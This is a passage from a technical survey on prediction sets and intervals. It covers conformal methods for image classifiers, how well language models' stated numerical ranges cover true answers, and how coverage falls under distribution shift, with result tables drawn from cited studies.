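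Accuracy does not determine set size either. The conventional network was right more often than CLIP (76% against 72%), yet its APS sets were four times as large. APS depends on all the predicted probabilities, including the small ones, which do not affect accuracy.

*Benchmarking non-conformity score functions*, from May 2026, found a similar weakness in ViT-B16, a transformer network with 81% accuracy on ImageNet. The benchmark averages set size over many allowed error rates, from 0.1% up to the model's own error rate. Sets averaged 25.8 labels for APS and 11.4 for RAPS, although tuning the RAPS penalty, which the benchmark kept fixed, might have improved its result. The smallest sets, averaging 6.9 labels, came from scoring each label by the distance between the network's output for the image and its average output for calibration images with that label. Scores of this kind gave the smallest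 sets for every combination of model and dataset except two older networks on ImageNet.

### Coverage for each class

Class-wise coverage is the share of cases with a given true label whose sets include that label. The requirement is

P(Y ∈ C(X) | Y = y) ≥ 1 − α for every label y

Low class-wise coverage doesn't prove that the predicted probabilities are wrong. Grouping regression cases by outcome can mislead in the same way, as an earlier section explained, because even perfect intervals miss the most extreme outcomes. In classification, suppose two diseases have identical symptoms, and 95% of patients with those symptoms have the common one. A set containing only the common disease has exactly 95% coverage for these patients, but class-wise coverage for the rare disease is zero. A doctor may still insist on high class-wise coverage, because missing the rare disease could be fatal.

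When the image determines the label, uneven coverage across classes shows which kinds of image the model handles badly. In *Class-Conditional Conformal Prediction with Many Classes*, Ding, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023) ran standard conformal prediction on ImageNet at the 90% level. Overall coverage was 89.8%, but it was 99.2% for flamingos and 50.8% for water jugs.

Rare classes are especially at risk of low coverage, because a class that makes up 0.01% of cases can hardly affect marginal coverage. Classifiers also learn little about rare classes and tend to give them probabilities near zero.

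The direct remedy is Mondrian conformal prediction, which sets a separate threshold for each class. It guarantees coverage within each class, but at the 90% level every prediction set includes the label of any class with fewer than nine calibration cases. Even a class with ten cases has an 11% chance of true coverage below 80%.

Ding and colleagues propose a compromise that groups classes with similar scores and gives each group one threshold. Very rare classes use a threshold based on all classes. On ImageNet, with LAC scores, they compared the three options:

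| Thresholds | Labels per set, 10 calibration cases per class | Average class gap from 90% (points) | Labels per set, 75 cases per class | Average class gap from 90% (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One for all classes | 1.9 | 5.2 | 1.9 | 5.2 |
| One per class | 354.4 | 7.7 | 4.2 | 2.8 |
| One per group of classes | 2.5 | 4.9 | 2.7 | 2.8 |

Most of the 354 labels are included because of the nine-case minimum. Classes average ten cases each, but if cases fall into classes at random, about a third of the classes will have eight or fewer. The labels of those classes, roughly 330, then appear in every set.

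The conflict is sharper when some classes are rare. Ding, Fermanian and Salmon (2025), in *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification*, used Pl@ntNet-300K, a collection of plant photographs covering 1,081 species, most of them rare. At the 90% level, standard sets contained 1.57 species on average, but 421 species had coverage of 50% or less. With a separate threshold for each species, no species had coverage that low, but the sets contained 780 species on average, more than most people would search through to identify a plant.

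Their alternative divides each label's probability by how common the label is in the training data. A species with a probability of 2% that makes up 0.01% of the photographs gets a ratio of 200, while one with a probability of 60% that makes up 3% gets 20, so the rare species enters the set first. With these ratios as the conformal score, the sets had 2.57 species on average, and the number of species with coverage of 50% or less fell to 180. The overall guarantee of 90% still holds, but it doesn't apply to each species individually.

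These counts of species are rough, because 69% of them have fewer than ten test photographs. A species with a single photograph has a measured coverage of either 0% or 100%. However, averages over species were similar in a reduced version of the data with 100 test photographs for each species.

Class-wise thresholds can also add many wrong classes to the prediction sets. *Benchmarking non-conformity score functions* tested this on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, after cutting ten classes to a tenth of their usual size. Each of those ten then made up about 0.1% of the images but appeared in 7% to 28% of the sets, depending on the non-conformity score.

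### Coverage and calibration error

Coverage and expected calibration error (ECE) tend to rank methods alike when the methods share an uncorrected fault. An overconfident model gives its top label too much probability. This raises ECE, and it lowers coverage because the simple method stops adding labels too early. This probably explains why Kompa and colleagues found nearly the same ranking for both measures on distorted photographs, where every method's average coverage was below 95%.

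If higher coverage counts as better, an underconfident model can rank near the top on coverage but near the bottom on expected calibration error (ECE). Suppose a model with ten labels is right 99% of the time but gives its top label a probability of only 0.60 and spreads the rest evenly over the other nine. Its 95% prediction sets contain nine labels and almost always include the true one, but its ECE is 39 points.

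Conformal prediction also removes the link between calibration and marginal coverage, because it brings every model to the same marginal coverage, however poor its probabilities. Dabah and Tirer tested this with temperature scaling, choosing the temperature that minimised ECE. For a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100 at the 90% level, marginal coverage stayed within 0.1 points of the target, but APS sets grew from an average of 5.31 labels to 9.14. Coverage became more even across classes. For the 5% of classes furthest from 90%, the average gap shrank from 12.6 to 9.0 points. LAC sets hardly changed, averaging 1.62 labels before scaling and 1.57 after.

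Fillioux and colleagues also found that APS sets grew in the newer vision models, and they attribute this to the flatter probabilities that a higher temperature produces. Better calibration can therefore make prediction sets larger, so a user who wants small sets may prefer the model with the worse ECE.

### Intervals for the probability itself

A prediction set is meant to contain the true label, but a user may instead want to know how reliable the predicted probability is. For example, a model may give a 70% chance of illness when the true chance is 50%. Some methods give a credible interval for the class probability, such as 60% to 80%. This interval resembles a confidence interval for f(x) in regression and is just as hard to check, because we can observe whether a patient is ill but not the true probability of illness.

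In *Comparing the quality of neural network uncertainty estimates for classification problems*, Ries, Baiyasi and colleagues (2023) faced this difficulty at Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research centre. They wanted to find small hidden objects in aerial images that record hundreds of wavelengths for every pixel. To save analysts' time, they would treat a pixel as settled if its whole 80% interval for the probability of a target lay above 0.8 or below 0.2. Five methods settled between 27% and 81% of the pixels in the same scene. A method may settle more pixels because it estimates the probabilities better or because it is overconfident, and the results from this scene could not distinguish between these explanations.

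They therefore simulated data with two classes and two features, using a formula that gives the true probability at every point. They generated 100 datasets, fitted each method to every one, and counted how often the 90% intervals contained the true probability:

| Method | Coverage | Average width | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian network, Markov chain Monte Carlo | 91% | 0.22 | 0.04 |
| Bayesian network, variational inference | 59% | 0.38 | 0.08 |
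| Ensemble | 48% | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| Bootstrap | 84% | 0.25 | 0.04 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 67% | 0.15 | 0.04 |
| Gaussian process | 98% | 0.36 | 0.05 |

Markov chain Monte Carlo, which draws weights from the posterior through a long simulation, was the only method with coverage close to 90%, but it is slow. Variational inference had the widest intervals and still missed 41% of the time, so its intervals must often have been in the wrong place.

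Four methods had the same expected calibration error (ECE), although their coverage ranged from 48% to 91%. This is possible because ECE depends only on the single probability a model reports, not on the interval around it. For example, the intervals 0.67–0.69 and 0.63–0.73 have the same midpoint, 0.68, so they could come from models with identical ECE. If the true probability is 0.70, only the second interval contains it.

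The ensemble's result also bears on whether ensembles are overconfident. The missing noise term could explain most of their undercoverage in regression, but not here, because an interval for the probability itself needs no noise term. Ries and colleagues attribute the undercoverage here to the ensemble's networks all learning from the same data, which means their spread doesn't measure how much the answer would change with different data. The bootstrap, which resamples the data, had much better coverage without needing more computation.

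This result comes from one artificial problem with very small networks, and other methods can err in the opposite direction. In a similar simulation, *Quantifying Intrinsic Uncertainty in Classification via Deep Dirichlet Mixture Networks* (2019) reports that its 95% intervals contained the true probability 98% of the time.

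## Do language models' stated intervals contain the answer?

A large language model, a network trained to continue text, can answer a numerical question with a range or a single number. In *QuantSightBench*, Qin and Andriushchenko (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-5.1 for the population of Montreal in 2027. It answered about 4.76 million and, without being asked, gave a plausible range of 4.52 to 4.96 million. To test such ranges, researchers ask for an interval at a stated level, such as 90%, for many questions with known answers, and count how often the answer falls inside the interval.

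A language model generates its stated interval as text, just as it generates the rest of its reply. Conformal prediction and deep ensembles derive the widths of their intervals from data, but a language model that writes "90%" has usually fitted no error model. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) argues that these models have learned how people express confidence, but not how often people are right when they express it.

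### Estimates of existing quantities

Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025) introduced FermiEval in *LLMs are Overconfident*. It is a set of rough estimation problems from the Science Olympiad, a student competition, such as estimating how many pounds of ants there are on Earth. The model gives two whole numbers, L and U, and its interval runs from 10^L to 10^U. The researchers tested small, cheap models, including GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, on 500 questions. The models' 99% intervals contained the answer only 65% of the time on average.

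Asking GPT-4o-mini for a higher confidence level hardly changed its coverage, which was 63% at the 90% level, 59% at 95% and 64% at 99%. At the 99% level, the interval score adds 200 times the distance between each missed answer and the interval, and GPT-4o-mini's average score was 238. Unless its intervals were very wide, the missed answers were on average about three powers of ten outside them.

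Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, put 400 questions to eleven models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The questions were about statistics that can be calculated from surveys and databases, such as the percentage of Germans who are extremely high in conscientiousness. The models' 95% intervals contained the correct answer between 9% and 44% of the time. Larger models did better. Coverage was 42.6% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 9.5% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

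Renda, Ross and colleagues (2025) got better results in *OpenEstimate*, where they asked older models such as o4-mini for a probability distribution for each of 178 similar statistics. For salaries and health data, more than 80% of the true values fell within two standard deviations of the best models' estimates, compared with 95% for a Gaussian distribution. For company finances, it took three standard deviations to include more than 80%. The researchers also found some underconfidence in the salary data, so the direction of the error can depend on the subject.

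### Forecasts

The ant question has one fixed answer, so all the uncertainty is model uncertainty, whereas a forecast also has to allow for noise. Qin and Andriushchenko tested eleven models on 1,000 forecasting questions taken from news articles, such as how large the year's silver shortage would be. The outcomes fell between September 2025 and January 2026. The models could search an archive of about 320,000 articles before giving a median and the lower and upper limits of a 90% interval.

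None of the models reached 90% coverage. Gemini 3.1 Pro came closest at 79.1%, followed by Grok 4 (76.4%) and GPT-5.4 (75.3%), while DeepSeek v3.2 was lowest at 61.5%. With 1,000 questions, the standard error is about 1.5 percentage points, so chance cannot explain the shortfalls from 90%. Coverage was also lower for larger quantities. Most models' intervals contained more than 80% of answers between 1 and 10, but less than 65% of those above 100,000.

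*Predictive Credit* (Ning, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how well DeepSeek V4 Pro could forecast machine-learning experiments. It read a description of a model and a planned change to it, then predicted how much the change would improve or worsen the results. Its 80% intervals contained the actual change in results 51.4% of the time.

These tests used different nominal levels. To make the results comparable, the last column of the table shows how many times wider the intervals would have to be to reach their nominal coverage, assuming Gaussian errors.

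| Test | Nominal level | Coverage | Widening needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epstein and colleagues, October 2025 | 99% | 65% (average) | 2.8 times |
| Hobor and colleagues, April 2026 | 95% | 9–44% | 3.4–17 times |
| Qin and Andriushchenko, April 2026 | 90% | 61.5–79.1% | 1.3–1.9 times |
| Ning and colleagues, October 2026 | 80% | 51.4% | 1.8 times |

There is less evidence on the coverage of the newest models. *CausalDS* (Leban, Saarinen and Sun, 2026) tested GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and others on artificial datasets, each with a story about how the variables cause one another. The models could write and run code, so their intervals could come from a proper statistical calculation. However, some of the datasets contain noisy measurements of important variables, and a standard formula would ignore the extra error. The leaderboard combines interval scores with the errors of single-number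 answers into one numerical score, and does not list coverage separately. GPT-6 Astra had the best overall result, but several other models, including Claude Fable 5.1, did slightly better on the numerical score.

Newer models also differ in how well they judge single answers. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) asked models for their confidence in each answer. Among answers given at least 90% confidence, GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 98.5% confidence but was right only 82.9% of the time. Claude Fable 5 was well calibrated in this range, averaging 94.5% confidence and answering correctly 94.8% of the time. However, judging whether one answer is right is a different task from choosing the ends of an interval.

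### Weak points of the tests

If a model has seen the answer in training, a very narrow interval can be correct, so we learn little from its coverage about how it would do on questions it can't answer from memory. Hobor and colleagues and Renda and colleagues therefore used statistics unlikely to appear in print, and Leban and colleagues generated new data. Qin and Andriushchenko used only models whose training data ended before September 2025, but two of the three sample questions they print had answers that were already public by then. One was about the annual climate finance that rich countries promised by 2035, which governments had agreed in November 2024, and the other was about the death toll of the Air India crash of June 2025. Questions like these probably make coverage look better than it would be for true forecasts.

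Answer keys can also be wrong. One FermiEval question asks how many pennies it would take to cover Pennsylvania, and the key gives 10^13. The state's area is about 119,000 square kilometres and a penny covers 2.85 square centimetres, so the answer is about 4 × 10^14. An interval of 10^14 to 10^15 would contain the correct answer but count as a miss. The paper prints only four questions, too few to show how common such errors are.

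The wording of the prompt also matters. Hobor and colleagues asked for a "95% confidence interval", which in a survey report usually covers only sampling error. For a 40% result among 500 respondents, that is about 4 points either way. A model that imitated such reports would give intervals far too narrow for a guess made without seeing the survey. Renda and colleagues told their models more explicitly what the uncertainty should describe.

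Finally, models don't answer every question. In tests by Hobor and colleagues, DeepSeek-Reasoner at its lowest reasoning setting gave no valid answer to 88.8% of the questions, because it used up its text allowance on reasoning. The questions it did answer were apparently the easy ones, since its typical error on them was 5.9%, compared with about 25% at higher settings, when it answered most or all of the questions.

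### Why are the intervals too narrow?

Epstein and colleagues propose a "perception tunnel", in which the model has a reasonable distribution for the answer but each time uses only a random slice of it, containing a share β of the probability. An interval at level 1 − α then contains only (1 − α)β of the full distribution. With β = 0.65, that is 58.5% at the 90% level and 64% at the 99% level, roughly as observed for GPT-4o-mini. Under this theory, the shortfall is also larger at higher levels, as Qin and Andriushchenko found for three models. However, a model that writes much the same interval whatever level the user requests would produce the same pattern, so these results don't establish that the slice exists.

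Another explanation is that models assign too much confidence to their own answers. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) asked for a model's confidence in each of the four options of a multiple-choice question. The four figures should add up to 100%, but they totaled between 135% and 243% when the prompt presented each option as the user's answer, and between 198% and 315% when it presented each option as the model's own.

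### Changing the prompt

When Qin and Andriushchenko specified the 90% level instead of leaving it open, coverage rose from 68.2% to 75.3% for GPT-5.4 and from 67.0% to 73.6% for Claude Opus 4.6. The interval score also improved, so the gain in coverage outweighed the penalty for wider intervals.

More reasoning had mixed effects. It raised Claude Opus 4.5's coverage of the news questions from 65% to 73%, but GPT-5.1's coverage stayed between 76% and 78%. In Hobor and colleagues' tests, it widened the intervals without significantly improving coverage. Similarly, when Ning and colleagues added a written explanation of why the planned change should work, the 80% intervals became 21% wider but coverage fell slightly, to 49.3%.

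For questions with a fixed list of answers, *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* (2025) found that asking a model for the probability of each answer gave better calibration than asking for a single confidence figure. But for numerical answers, Renda and colleagues found no important difference between asking directly for a distribution's parameters and asking for five quantiles.

### Using many answers or known errors

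If the perception tunnel exists, one can ask the same question many times and combine the replies. The combined 90% interval would run from the 5% quantile of the lower ends to the 95% quantile of the upper ends. Epstein and colleagues prove that, under their theory, this recovers the model's full distribution, but that distribution may be wrong. They did not test this method in their experiments, and they dropped a related sampling method because of its cost.

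They did test a cheaper substitute. Before a model writes its next piece of text, it computes a probability for each possible continuation. If the reply has to be a single exponent, these probabilities form a distribution over exponents, from which one can build an interval without asking for it. They also applied conformalised quantile regression, using another 500 questions with known answers. For GPT-4o-mini, the results were:

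| Nominal level | Coverage, stated interval | Coverage, from probabilities | Interval score, stated | Interval score, from probabilities | Interval score, conformal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 63% | 85% | 27.9 | 33.3 | 20.8 |
| 95% | 59% | 89% | 55.6 | 52.7 | 42.7 |
| 99% | 64% | 90% | 237.6 | 191.0 | 109.0 |

The model's internal probabilities thus reflect more uncertainty than its stated intervals, although at the 90% level they gave better coverage but a worse score. Conformal adjustment brought coverage close to nominal for all the models in the main test and had the best scores. Epstein and colleagues don't report the widths of the adjusted intervals. The scores imply only that the average width was below 21 powers of ten at the 90% level and below 109 at the 99% level, so the intervals could have been too wide to be useful.

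Hobor and colleagues divided each calibration error by the width of the stated interval, and the resulting thresholds were typically between 2 and 5. By their formula, the corrected interval extends that many widths on each side of the estimate, so it is four to ten times as wide as the original, not two to five times as they describe it. Suppose a model estimates 35% and gives an interval from 30% to 40%. With a threshold of 2, the corrected interval runs from 15% to 55%. With a threshold of 5, it runs from zero, where it is cut off, to 85%.

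Coverage was close to 95% for most combinations of model and subject. Hobor and colleagues recommend at least 15 calibration questions per combination, but a finite conformal interval at the 95% level requires 19. There is also a trade-off between coverage and interval width when language models grade texts. In *Robust Conformal Consensus* (2026), the conformal methods that reliably reached 90% coverage of the reference scores had the widest intervals, and some methods with narrower intervals often fell below 85%.

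Training may eventually reduce the need for such corrections. *Reinforcement Learning over Predictive Distributions for LLM Regression* (2026) rewards a model for the quality of its whole distribution of sampled answers. After this training, the spread of the samples matched the size of the errors better than after ordinary fine-tuning. *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression* (2026) uses a small added model to estimate that spread from the network's internal activity, without drawing samples. The resulting intervals contain close to the nominal share of the language model's own sampled answers, but they could still miss the true value too often if the language model is overconfident.

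### Answer sets for multiple-choice questions

Multiple-choice questions turn the task into classification. *Length Optimization in Conformal Prediction* (2024) describes the usual procedure, using Llama 2 as the model. The researcher takes the scores that the model gives to A, B, C and D as possible next pieces of text and converts them to four probabilities. The LAC method then uses these probabilities to form a set of answers, as it does with labels for images.

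Coverage is close to nominal by design, so set size distinguishes models. As a baseline, a set chosen without reading the question must include an average of 3.6 out of four options to contain the right answer 90% of the time. In *Conformal Prediction with Large Language Models for Multi-Choice Question Answering* (2023), sets built for 90% coverage averaged 2.4 options for marketing questions but 3.6 for college chemistry, no better than the baseline.

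Sets can still be this large in recent tests. *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (2026) compared Qwen, a Chinese model family, with Jais, which was built for Arabic and English. The table gives 95% ranges for a single random calibration split at the 90% level:

| Model and language | Coverage | Share of options in the set |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, English | 86.0–93.5% | 56–68% |
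| Qwen, Arabic | 86.7–92.5% | 73–82% |
| Jais, English | 86.1–93.5% | 81–89% |
| Jais, Arabic | 86.9–93.1% | 86–92% |

For Jais in Arabic, the range includes 90%, the figure for a blind choice. The English and Arabic questions came from different exams, so the gap between languages may reflect a difference in question difficulty.

Average set size tells us little that accuracy doesn't. *Conformal Sets in Multiple-Choice Question Answering under Black-Box Settings* (2025) found that more accurate models needed smaller sets for the same coverage. But each set also gives information about an individual question. A doctor who gets three options knows that the model has not narrowed the answer to one, which she could not learn from an accuracy of 80% over a whole exam.

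Good models can have small sets even without calibration. *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty* (2026) gives each answer letter a lower and an upper probability and builds sets from these. On two science benchmarks, the sets averaged 1.14 to 1.50 letters and included the right one for 89% to 98% of questions. The paper also grouped questions with similar probability ranges and compared each group's accuracy with its average range. Accuracy was inside the range in 24 of 30 groups and below it in the other six, where the ranges were overconfident.

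Open-ended questions have no list of options, so the candidates have to come from the model. *ConU* (2024) samples several answers to each question and uses conformal prediction to decide which to keep. For Llama 3 70B on trivia questions, it kept an average of 1.03 answers per question. But if the correct answer isn't among the samples, no threshold can add it.

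## What happens to coverage when the data change?

Most of the coverage figures so far come from random splits, where the test cases resemble the training cases. Once a model is in use, the inputs may change, for example if a bank whose model was trained on Oslo flats starts lending against mountain cabins. The relation between inputs and outcome can also change, as when prices rise. Outcomes may also move into a new range, for example if the bank takes on flats worth 30 million kroner when the training data include none above 20 million.

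The conformal intervals of ±900,000 kroner from an earlier example illustrate how much such changes can reduce coverage, if we assume Gaussian errors. If every price rises by 430,000 kroner, about 10% of the mean price, coverage falls from 95% to about 85%, and almost all the misses are above the interval. If the errors instead double in size, as they might for cabins, coverage falls to 67%. Doubling the width of the intervals would restore coverage to 95%, but widening them by half would raise it only to 86%.

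Few methods widen their intervals reliably enough. Basic split conformal intervals have a constant width. Networks that predict quantiles or noise can vary the width, but they learn those widths from familiar cases, and training doesn't penalise narrow intervals for kinds of home that never appeared in the data. Ensembles and Gaussian processes can allow for more model uncertainty on unfamiliar cases, but an ensemble's intervals stay narrow if its networks all make the same mistake about cabins. A general rise in prices is even harder to handle, because the flat's features stay the same and no method can detect the change from them alone.

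### Rotated, shifted and corrupted images

In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019), Ovadia and colleagues trained image classifiers on ordinary pictures and recorded their predictions for altered ones. They found that deep ensembles performed best on the altered pictures, while stochastic variational inference (SVI) was promising on small datasets but hard to train on large ones. In 2021, Kompa and colleagues used these predictions to measure the coverage of 95% prediction sets without conformal correction.

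The alterations varied by dataset. The researchers rotated the MNIST digits by 15 to 180 degrees. They also shifted MNIST and CIFAR-10 images sideways, so that pixels leaving one edge returned at the other. For CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, they used 16 kinds of corruption, such as noise, blur and fog, each at five strengths. The table gives average coverage over all the alterations of each type, with the average number of labels per set in brackets:

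| Method | MNIST, rotated | MNIST, shifted | CIFAR-10, shifted | CIFAR-10, corrupted | ImageNet, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 47% (1.7) | 48% (1.8) | 93% (1.5) | 82% (1.8) | 85% (81) |
| Temperature scaling | 52% (2.3) | 54% (2.3) | 97% (2.1) | 90% (2.6) | 88% (105) |
| Dropout | 55% (2.3) | 53% (2.4) | 97% (2.1) | 89% (2.3) | 86% (88) |
| Last-layer dropout | 55% (2.3) | 54% (2.4) | 92% (1.7) | 82% (1.7) | 87% (88) |
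| SVI | 71% (4.9) | 75% (5.7) | 95% (1.9) | 88% (2.2) | – |
| Last-layer SVI | 57% (2.6) | 54% (2.3) | 93% (1.5) | 82% (1.8) | 78% (66) |
| Ensemble | 52% (2.1) | 54% (2.3) | 98% (1.9) | 91% (2.4) | 92% (105) |

Coverage fell furthest on MNIST, the easiest dataset, where every method had covered more than 99% of the unaltered digits. After a rotation of 15 degrees, all seven methods still had at least 95% coverage. Larger rotations caused many more misses, but coverage recovered somewhat beyond about 120 degrees. Kompa and colleagues attribute the recovery to digits such as 0 and 8, which look the same upside down. An upside-down 6 looks like a 9, so some of the misses are due more to ambiguous images than to a flaw in the model.

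They rate SVI best on MNIST because it had the highest coverage and its sets grew with the size of the shift. But much of that coverage comes from the size of the sets. On rotated digits, random sets with the same average size as SVI's, 4.9 of the ten digits, would include the right one 49% of the time, so SVI was about 22 points better than chance. Dropout, which averaged 2.3 labels per set, was about 32 points better than chance.

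Sideways shifts had much less effect on CIFAR-10. Ensembles and temperature scaling both had at least 95% coverage at every shift size, and ensembles did so with smaller sets. All methods returned their largest sets at a shift of 16 pixels, which moves the centre of the image to its edge.

Corruption reduced coverage more, and stronger corruption reduced it further. On CIFAR-10, each method had 80 tests at each strength, one for each combination of 16 corruptions and five training runs. Up to the third strength, ensembles and dropout had at least 95% coverage in at least half of these tests. For these methods, the averages in the table therefore combine good coverage under mild corruption with poor coverage under severe corruption.

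On ImageNet, the prediction sets became six to eight times as large but still missed the true label more often. The ensemble's sets grew from 13 labels to 105, and its miss rate rose from 3% to 8%. For last-layer SVI, the miss rate rose from 7% to 22%.

Kompa and colleagues suggest using the width of the sets as a rough warning of distribution shift. This is attractive because a user can measure width without knowing any outcomes. But a small increase in width can accompany a large loss of coverage. On rotated digits, the ordinary network's sets grew only from 1.0 to 1.7 labels while its coverage halved.

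### Comparing coverage at equal width

Larger sets usually cover more, so Kompa and colleagues also tried to compare methods at the same width. For each strength of corruption, they plotted coverage against width for all methods and types of corruption, and fitted a straight line through the points. They calculated the share of each method's points that lay above the line. On ImageNet, ensembles had the largest share at every strength. On CIFAR-10, both ensembles and dropout did well throughout.

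The line depends on the methods being compared, so it can only rank them against each other. Suppose two methods return sets of equal size, with 95% and 85% coverage. The line passes between them at 90%, and the first method is above it. If severe corruption lowers their coverage to 55% and 45%, the line drops to 50% and the first method is still above it, although its sets now miss the truth 45% of the time. Adding a very poor method would lower the line and improve the results of all the others.

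A straight line is also the wrong shape for the relationship between coverage and set size, because coverage cannot exceed 100% and so levels off as sets grow. A fitted line tends to run below the points for medium-sized sets and above those for the smallest and largest, which favours methods with medium-sized sets.

On ImageNet, ensembles and temperature scaling both averaged about 105 labels per set, but average coverage was 92% for ensembles and 88% for temperature scaling. This supports the ranking, though it comes from a single training run per method.

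### New countries, new hospitals and new ranges

Artificial corruptions are easy to grade, but they may not resemble the changes that occur in practice. In 2023, Gustafsson and colleagues built a benchmark of eight regression datasets, six real and two synthetic, in which the test images differ from the training images in more realistic ways. They added two synthetic variants and two baselines with no change. All the images are small, and each dataset has about 6,600 to 20,600 training images.

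They compared ten methods at the 90% level, five of which give an interval for every image. Before testing, they corrected each method's intervals on validation images, using the same step as conformalised quantile regression (CQR), so that coverage there was exactly 90%. A missing noise term, which explained much of the undercoverage in earlier comparisons, therefore can't explain it here. The table shows test coverage for the five methods:

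| Dataset | Change between training and test | Split conformal | Plain ensemble | Network with predicted noise | Deep ensemble | CQR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of cells | None | 91.2% | 89.9% | 90.3% | 90.1% | 90.5% |
| Cells, tails | Trained on 50–150 cells, tested on 1–200 | 55.4% | 50.1% | 54.4% | 58.7% | 52.2% |
| Cells, gap | Trained without the middle range | 64.0% | 67.7% | 66.0% | 70.7% | 64.5% |
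| Angle of a chair | None | 90.5% | 91.0% | 90.2% | 91.0% | 90.6% |
| Chairs, tails | Trained on 15–75°, tested on 0–90° | 61.6% | 61.2% | 62.3% | 61.7% | 66.1% |
| Chairs, gap | Trained without 30–60° | 66.0% | 75.0% | 69.4% | 73.1% | 69.6% |
| Wealth, from satellite images | Different African countries | 87.1% | 87.3% | 84.5% | 86.6% | 82.4% |
| Volume of a heart chamber | Trained on contracted hearts, tested on filled ones | 60.3% | 70.7% | 73.1% | 79.6% | 71.1% |
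| Size of a brain tumour | Different patients, chosen at random | 88.6% | 87.8% | 87.4% | 86.8% | 87.9% |
| Size of a skin lesion | Trained in Austria, tested in Australia | 70.8% | 74.2% | 79.7% | 82.3% | 72.0% |
| Area of cell nuclei in tissue | Different hospitals | 84.1% | 81.3% | 58.9% | 54.9% | 68.4% |
| Area of buildings, from the air | Trained on two US cities, tested on rural Austria | 63.8% | 77.2% | 69.9% | 81.2% | 76.3% |

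Coverage was close to 90% on the two baselines and below 90% on every other dataset, including for the two conformal methods. Tests at the 80% and 95% levels gave similar results. The low coverage doesn't contradict the conformal guarantee, which doesn't apply to those other datasets. Gustafsson and colleagues warn that such guarantees can give users a false sense of security if nobody checks the assumptions.

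The synthetic datasets let us estimate coverage for cell counts that were absent from training. If the test images are spread evenly over the range, half of those in "cells, tails" have a number of cells seen in training. The methods' overall coverage was 50% to 59%, so if coverage was 90% for that half, it was only about 10% to 27% for the other half. The same calculation for "cells, gap" gives about 38% to 51% within the gap. The networks did better in a gap between training values than beyond them, but their intervals were much too narrow in both cases.

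In another test, Gustafsson and colleagues increased the change in the data over four steps, and coverage fell at each step. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026) reports a similar decline in engineering data, discussed in the next section.

On the six real datasets, the five methods' average coverage ranged from 76% to 80%, so the choice of method mattered less than the dataset. Ensembles did best overall, as they had on corrupted photographs, but the deep ensemble also had the lowest coverage on the real data, 54.9% on tissue from different hospitals. Split conformal prediction, which can't vary its width, covered 84.1% there. On the validation images, the deep ensemble's intervals were wider on average than split conformal prediction's (1,109 pixels against 994). Either the deep ensemble's predictions must have become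 much worse on the new tissue, or its intervals must have narrowed. It is hard to tell which, because Gustafsson and colleagues report widths only for validation images, and they don't know why the methods with variable widths struggled on this dataset.

The brain tumour result may partly reflect chance. The researchers assigned whole scans to the test set at random, so the test data did not differ systematically from the rest. The test set had more than 6,000 images, but they came from only about 97 scans. Slices of the same brain resemble each other, so a few unusual patients could explain a shortfall of one to three points.

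The severity of a shift is also hard to judge from its description. Gustafsson and colleagues replaced the images of rural Austria with ones of Vienna or a county in Washington State, expecting a smaller change from the US training cities, but coverage showed no clear trend. The increase in prediction error from validation to test images was a better guide. Larger increases generally went with lower coverage, with the tissue dataset as the main exception. However, a user can calculate that increase only after learning the true outcomes.

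### Declining to answer

If a model can't widen its intervals enough for unfamiliar cases, it might do better to detect those cases and return no interval. In this approach, called selective prediction, the model computes an uncertainty score for each case and returns an interval only if the score is below a threshold. Gustafsson and colleagues set the threshold so that the model would return intervals for 95% of the validation images, then measured coverage among the test images that received intervals.

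The other five methods in their comparison worked this way. Two used outlier scores, which measure how unusual an image looks to the network. Before its final layers, the network turns each image into a list of 512 numbers. The density score fits a mixture of four Gaussian distributions to the lists from the training images, and rejects a new image if its list is improbable under that mixture. The nearest-neighbour score uses the average distance to the ten closest training images. As a baseline, a third method used the network's own predicted noise variance. The table shows results for the network with predicted noise, with the share of images answered in brackets:

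| Dataset | All images | Density score | Nearest neighbours | Predicted variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cells, tails | 54.4% | 89.0% (54%) | 85.9% (57%) | 68.7% (69%) |
| Cells, gap | 66.0% | 89.1% (49%) | 87.4% (54%) | 65.3% (97%) |
| Chairs, tails | 62.3% | 90.2% (66%) | 86.0% (70%) | 64.8% (92%) |
| Chairs, gap | 69.4% | 91.2% (65%) | 91.2% (67%) | 69.0% (98%) |
| Wealth | 84.5% | 85.1% (94%) | 85.2% (93%) | 84.7% (93%) |
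| Heart volume | 73.1% | 75.2% (71%) | 73.5% (91%) | 74.8% (69%) |
| Brain tumours | 87.4% | 88.4% (97%) | 89.1% (95%) | 87.9% (98%) |
| Skin lesions | 79.7% | 82.2% (85%) | 81.3% (93%) | 80.0% (78%) |
| Tissue | 58.9% | 59.6% (91%) | 60.9% (85%) | 58.9% (100%) |
| Buildings | 69.9% | 76.5% (65%) | 65.2% (84%) | 72.6% (71%) |

The density score worked almost perfectly on the synthetic datasets. In "cells, tails", it rejected nearly half the images, and judging from the figures, the original intervals had covered only about 14% of those. The score hardly helped on the real datasets. It rejected 29% of the heart images, but the intervals would have covered about 68% of those, not much worse than the 75% for the rest.

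The nearest-neighbour score even lowered coverage on the aerial images. By the same calculation, about 94% of the intervals for the images it rejected would have contained the truth. Images that look unusual are not always harder to predict than familiar-looking ones. Changing the number of Gaussians or neighbours made no consistent difference. Gustafsson and colleagues suggest that real images may need a better model of what is normal, but they leave the question open.

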